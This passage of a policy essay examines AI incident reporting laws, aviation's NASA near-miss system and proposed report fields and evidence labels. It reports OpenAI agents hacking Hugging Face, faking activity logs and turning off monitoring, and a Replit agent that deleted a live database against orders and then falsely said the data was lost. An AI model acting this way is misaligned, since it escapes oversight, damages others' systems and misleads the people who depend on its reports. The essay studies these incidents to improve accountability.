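Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, worked through these conditions in July and found the answer "far from clear". At the time, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. A month later, according to Mission Local, the outside investigators reported that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. That comes close to meeting the first condition, but only if the agents faked the logs to get past OpenAI's monitoring.

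The second condition is probably met too, because OpenAI designed its test to draw out hacking skills on practice targets, not to elicit deception of OpenAI. Mission Local describes the law as covering incidents "outside of an evaluation", but that wording omits the qualifier and would exclude anything that happens during any test.

Arnold and Llerena think the third condition is the hardest to meet, because an intrusion that cost little money and hurt no one falls far short of 50 deaths. The opposite view is also reasonable, because the laws' definition of catastrophic risk lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model's evasion of its developer's control as ways a catastrophe could happen, and OpenAI's agents did both. A regulator could conclude that the incident showed a greater risk of mass harm than previously assumed, or only that one company's test environment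 had failed to contain its agents.

Bailey was therefore right about the practical outcome but too confident about the text. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the California office that receives the reports, told a hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold". The investigators published their finding about the logs more than two weeks later.

The state would have learned little from a report anyway. SB 53 would have given OpenAI 15 days to submit a confidential report with the date of the incident, the reason it qualified and a brief description. OpenAI published more than that within two days of its security team's alert.

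A later event fits the fourth category better. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This happened in the company's own use of the agents, so the exception for evaluations would not obviously apply, although the doubt about catastrophic risk remains. Outsiders have no way of knowing whether OpenAI filed a report with California.

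When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, it relied on older, broader laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major developer has found. No court has ruled on the allegations.

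### How aviation collects its near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn pilots at other airlines.

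The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American flying, set up a reporting program the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power or reason to punish pilots, took over receiving the reports. NASA still runs the program, which is called the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or flight attendant sends NASA an account of something that went wrong or nearly did. An analyst reads it and may call the reporter with questions. NASA then removes names and other identifying details, returns the slip with the reporter's name on it as a receipt, and adds the anonymous account to a public database. If the account reveals an urgent hazard, such as a confusing runway sign, NASA alerts whoever can fix it.

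The reporter also gets limited immunity. The FAA does not use these reports to punish people. If it learns of the mistake another way, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it waives the penalty when the pilot sent the report within ten days, broke the rule inadvertently and has had no other violation in five years. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of them to the authorities with the names attached.

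The system has collected more than two million reports. NASA warns users that the database can't show how often anything happens, because reporting is voluntary.

### What would carry over to AI

The AI Incident Database was modeled on aviation, but it has no investigators. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined all 962 incidents in the database as of March 2025. Its editors had begun asking developers and deployers for accounts of what went wrong, as happens in cybersecurity, but only 5.8 percent of new incidents had received one. Richards and her co-authors also found that incidents did not attract more accountability when a company was clearly identifiable. Many incidents involving large technology companies drew few or no formal responses.

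Using a separate operator would be easy to copy, but the state laws do nearly the opposite. Illinois sends every incident report directly to the attorney general, who also sues companies that break the law. In New York, the office that receives reports must consider passing them to the attorney general. A company's lawyers will write these reports very differently from how a pilot writes to NASA.

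Immunity could also cover individual employees. Some OpenAI staff noticed agents using a message board in May, two months before the break-in. With a confidential channel to a neutral body, they might have reported it to people who understood it. SB 53 protects some employees from retaliation, but only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who came across the message board while fixing an outage might not be protected.

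Immunity is riskier for companies than for pilots. Pilots are on the plane and share the danger of their own mistakes, but a company that tests its agents behind weak barriers saves money by putting other people's systems at risk. Aviation excludes accidents from immunity, which suggests where to draw the line. The Hugging Face intrusion did real damage to an outsider, so it would count as an accident and would not qualify. AISI's case would be a good candidate because a human maintainer rejected the agent's malicious code and there was no known harm.

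Removing names would protect identities much less than it does in aviation, because the United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a few companies train frontier models. Anyone who follows the industry could identify the developer from a single line about agents attacking a model-hosting site to find the answers to a hacking test. The yearly state summaries have the same problem, and an official protecting a company's identity may have to cut so much detail that other developers can't learn from what is left.

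AI incident reports have an advantage over pilots' reports because they can draw on an agent's log rather than on memory. A developer can also often run the same model on the same task a thousand times to see how frequently the failure recurs. The faked logs in the Hugging Face case show that investigators would need copies the agents could not alter.

### Proposals for wider reporting

Arnold and Llerena criticize the state laws for requiring a report only after a company has settled questions that often only an investigation can answer, such as whether a model deceived its developer or whether an event shows greater risk. They would instead require a report whenever an event is likely to change what the government or the public understands about the risks. Such events include unexpected behavior, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety measures, even if nobody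 was harmed. Their rule would also cover models that companies use only internally, which are usually the most capable and may run with fewer safeguards.

OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Fortune (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI's experience makes the request somewhat more credible, though a large company can also bear the cost of new rules more easily than a smaller rival. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier, stricter bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the intrusion.

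Newsom's office answered that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law does require a state department to recommend updates every year, but only to its definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The Hugging Face question depended on the definition of a critical safety incident, which isn't on that list, so the legislature would have to take it up without such a recommendation. New York has more room to adapt, because the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) allows the office in charge to add its own reporting requirements, including what a company must disclose after an incident.

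The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) lists 29 items of information about the event, the harm, the AI system and the setting in which people were using it. Seven of the items are mandatory. If countries and databases adopted the same items, researchers could compare and combine their records, which they can hardly do now. However, the framework is voluntary, and using a standard form doesn't ensure that anyone checks the answers.

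### The fields of an accurate report, and the Replit case

A report of an AI incident should let a stranger work out whether the event happened as told, under what conditions, and how common it might be. That takes at least eight pieces of information. The report should describe what happened, whether it was a test or ordinary use, and what part people played. It should cover the evidence and who has checked it, the harm done, and the exposure. It also needs a list of what remains unknown and a record of corrections, both of which most reports lack.

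In a well-known case from July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code from instructions in plain English. He had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission. The agent deleted the app's live database anyway, which held records on more than 1,000 executives and a similar number of companies. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried Replit's rollback function and it worked.

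| Field | Entry for the Replit case |
|---|---|
| What happened | An AI coding agent deleted a live database after its user had told it to change nothing, then wrongly said that the data could not be restored |
| Test or ordinary use | Ordinary use, by a customer trying out the product over several days |
| Human part | The user had ordered the freeze in words only. Replit had given the agent access to the live database, with nothing to block a deletion |
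| Evidence and who has checked it | Screenshots that the user posted. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. No outside investigator has published the full logs |
| Harm done | Temporary loss of the records, and the user's time |
| Exposure | The number of sessions in which the agent could alter a live database. Not public |
| What is unknown | Why the agent ran the command, why it gave a false answer about recovery, and how often either happens |
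| Corrections | The user recovered the data, so accounts of a permanent loss are wrong |

Many retellings mention the deletion but leave out the recovery. Others dwell on the agent's statement that it had "panicked". The agent wrote this after an angry user demanded to know what had gone wrong, so the statement is poor evidence of the cause, like the AI confessions that users posted on X. The report should quote it in the evidence field and still list the cause as unknown. It should also call the agent's answer about recovery false rather than a lie, since the agent may have had wrong information about Replit's product.

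The entry on the human role was the most useful. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. It also planned a mode in which the agent could discuss changes without making any. Neither measure required knowing why the agent had deleted the data.

Probably none of the four laws would have required a report, because nobody was injured, the data was recovered, and an ordinary coding assistant isn't on the EU's list of high-risk systems.

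### Believing too early and dismissing too early

Lemkin's first posts wrongly said that the data was gone, because the agent had told him so. But they also revealed a design flaw that could affect other Replit customers, which anyone who dismissed the posts as a stunt by a man with a large following would have missed. People were too quick to believe the Air Force drone story, while Dutch officials spent years wrongly dismissing parents who said they had done nothing wrong.

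Requiring more proof reduces the number of false reports that people act on, but increases the number of true reports that they dismiss. The right amount of proof depends on what someone intends to do with the report. A simple rule is to act when the probability that the report is true, multiplied by the harm that acting would prevent, is greater than the downside of acting.

In an invented example, a report describes a flaw that would do $2 million of damage if real. Having an engineer investigate would cost $20,000, and taking the product offline would cost $1.5 million.

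Investigate if the probability exceeds 20,000 ÷ 2,000,000 = 1 percent

Take the product offline if it exceeds 1,500,000 ÷ 2,000,000 = 75 percent

A report with a 30 percent chance of being true therefore justifies an investigation but not a shutdown. Treating belief as a yes-or-no decision leads people to do both or neither. The rule doesn't account for who bears the consequences, which mattered in the Dutch case. Checking the parents' complaints would have taken up the tax authority's time and embarrassed it, while ignoring them harmed the families.

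### Labels that can change

Reporting rules can require a notice at the first stage, before anything has been proved. Carmakers already have to report a crash that they have only read about in a newspaper. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours a developer has to report an incident can start once the developer has grounds for "a reasonable belief" that one has occurred. Such a notice needs a label that shows readers how much to rely on it.

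Most claims can be labeled alleged, confirmed or refuted. A claim is alleged when an identifiable person has made it and nobody with access to the evidence has settled it. It is confirmed when an independent investigator has checked the records, or when the party with the most to lose has admitted it. It is refuted when evidence contradicts it or its only source has withdrawn it. An alleged claim stays alleged if the company denies it or someone sues over it.

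These labels should apply to each claim separately, because the claims in a single story often differ widely in how well they are supported. In the Replit case, the deletion was at first alleged, then confirmed when Masad acknowledged it. The agent's claim that the data was unrecoverable was also alleged at first, then refuted when the rollback worked. The agent's supposed panic is still only alleged. A single label for the whole incident would misstate how well some of these claims are supported.

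Each label also needs a date and the name of whoever assigned it. An editor should keep refuted entries in the database, with the refutation at the top. Someone who looks up the killer drone story in 2027 should find that the colonel withdrew his account within a day. If the entry had disappeared, that reader wouldn't learn about the withdrawal and might suspect a cover-up.

People often drop labels when they retell a claim. The word "alleged" in a database rarely makes it into a headline, and an entry in the OECD monitor presented hundreds of screenshots as established harms. Putting the label in an entry's title, as the AI Incident Database does, makes it harder to drop. A claim that stays alleged for years can also damage a company or a person unfairly, so editors should record when they last looked for new evidence.

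### Cost, legal risk and silence

Under present state laws, a report amounts to a few sentences, so companies' objection that wider reporting would cost too much is hard to take seriously. The objection would be fair if a rule required a full investigation of everything. If a developer found 20,000 minor attempts by agents to exceed their permissions, and each took five hours to write up, the work would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 people working for a year. Detailed reports on the 50 worst cases, at 40 hours each, would take 2,000 hours, and a regular table could give the number and type of the rest. Arnold and Llerena propose a similar system, in which a company would send a brief notice while it was still dealing with an incident, send a fuller account afterward, and cover less urgent matters in periodic reports.

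The legal objection is stronger, because a candid report can become evidence in a lawsuit. California's complaint, for example, uses OpenAI's own admissions about the number of incidents. Arnold and Llerena also point out that companies that volunteer information now face more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. A company's lawyers might conclude that it is safest not to count incidents at all.

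A narrow protection would reduce that risk without excusing the harm. Courts and regulators could agree not to use the report itself against the company, while leaving the logs, emails and victims' testimony available to anyone who sues. Protection should depend on reporting promptly and accurately. Cruise would have lost it, because its report to regulators left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Arnold and Llerena add that a duty to report the results of risk assessments needs minimum standards for those assessments, or companies will have a reason to test less.

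Even with protection, some companies will not report incidents, and a $1 million fine is unlikely to make them. Reports from other people are a better check. All three state laws let members of the public report incidents, and the owners of affected sites have repeatedly been the ones to notice what agents had done. Illinois will also require yearly independent audits from 2028. The audits cover the law's section on safety frameworks, which includes a company's procedures for identifying and responding to incidents, but incident reporting is in a different section. An auditor could therefore approve the procedures without checking whether the company had reported everything it found.

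Companies also benefit from not reporting incidents when readers judge them by their totals. If one developer reports 40 incidents in a million agent runs and another reports five in 50,000, the first looks eight times worse, even though its rate is lower, at 40 per million compared with 100 per million. Publishing the number of runs alongside the number of incidents would much reduce this penalty for reporting. The report should also state how many runs the company searched and by what method, since a more thorough search finds more incidents.
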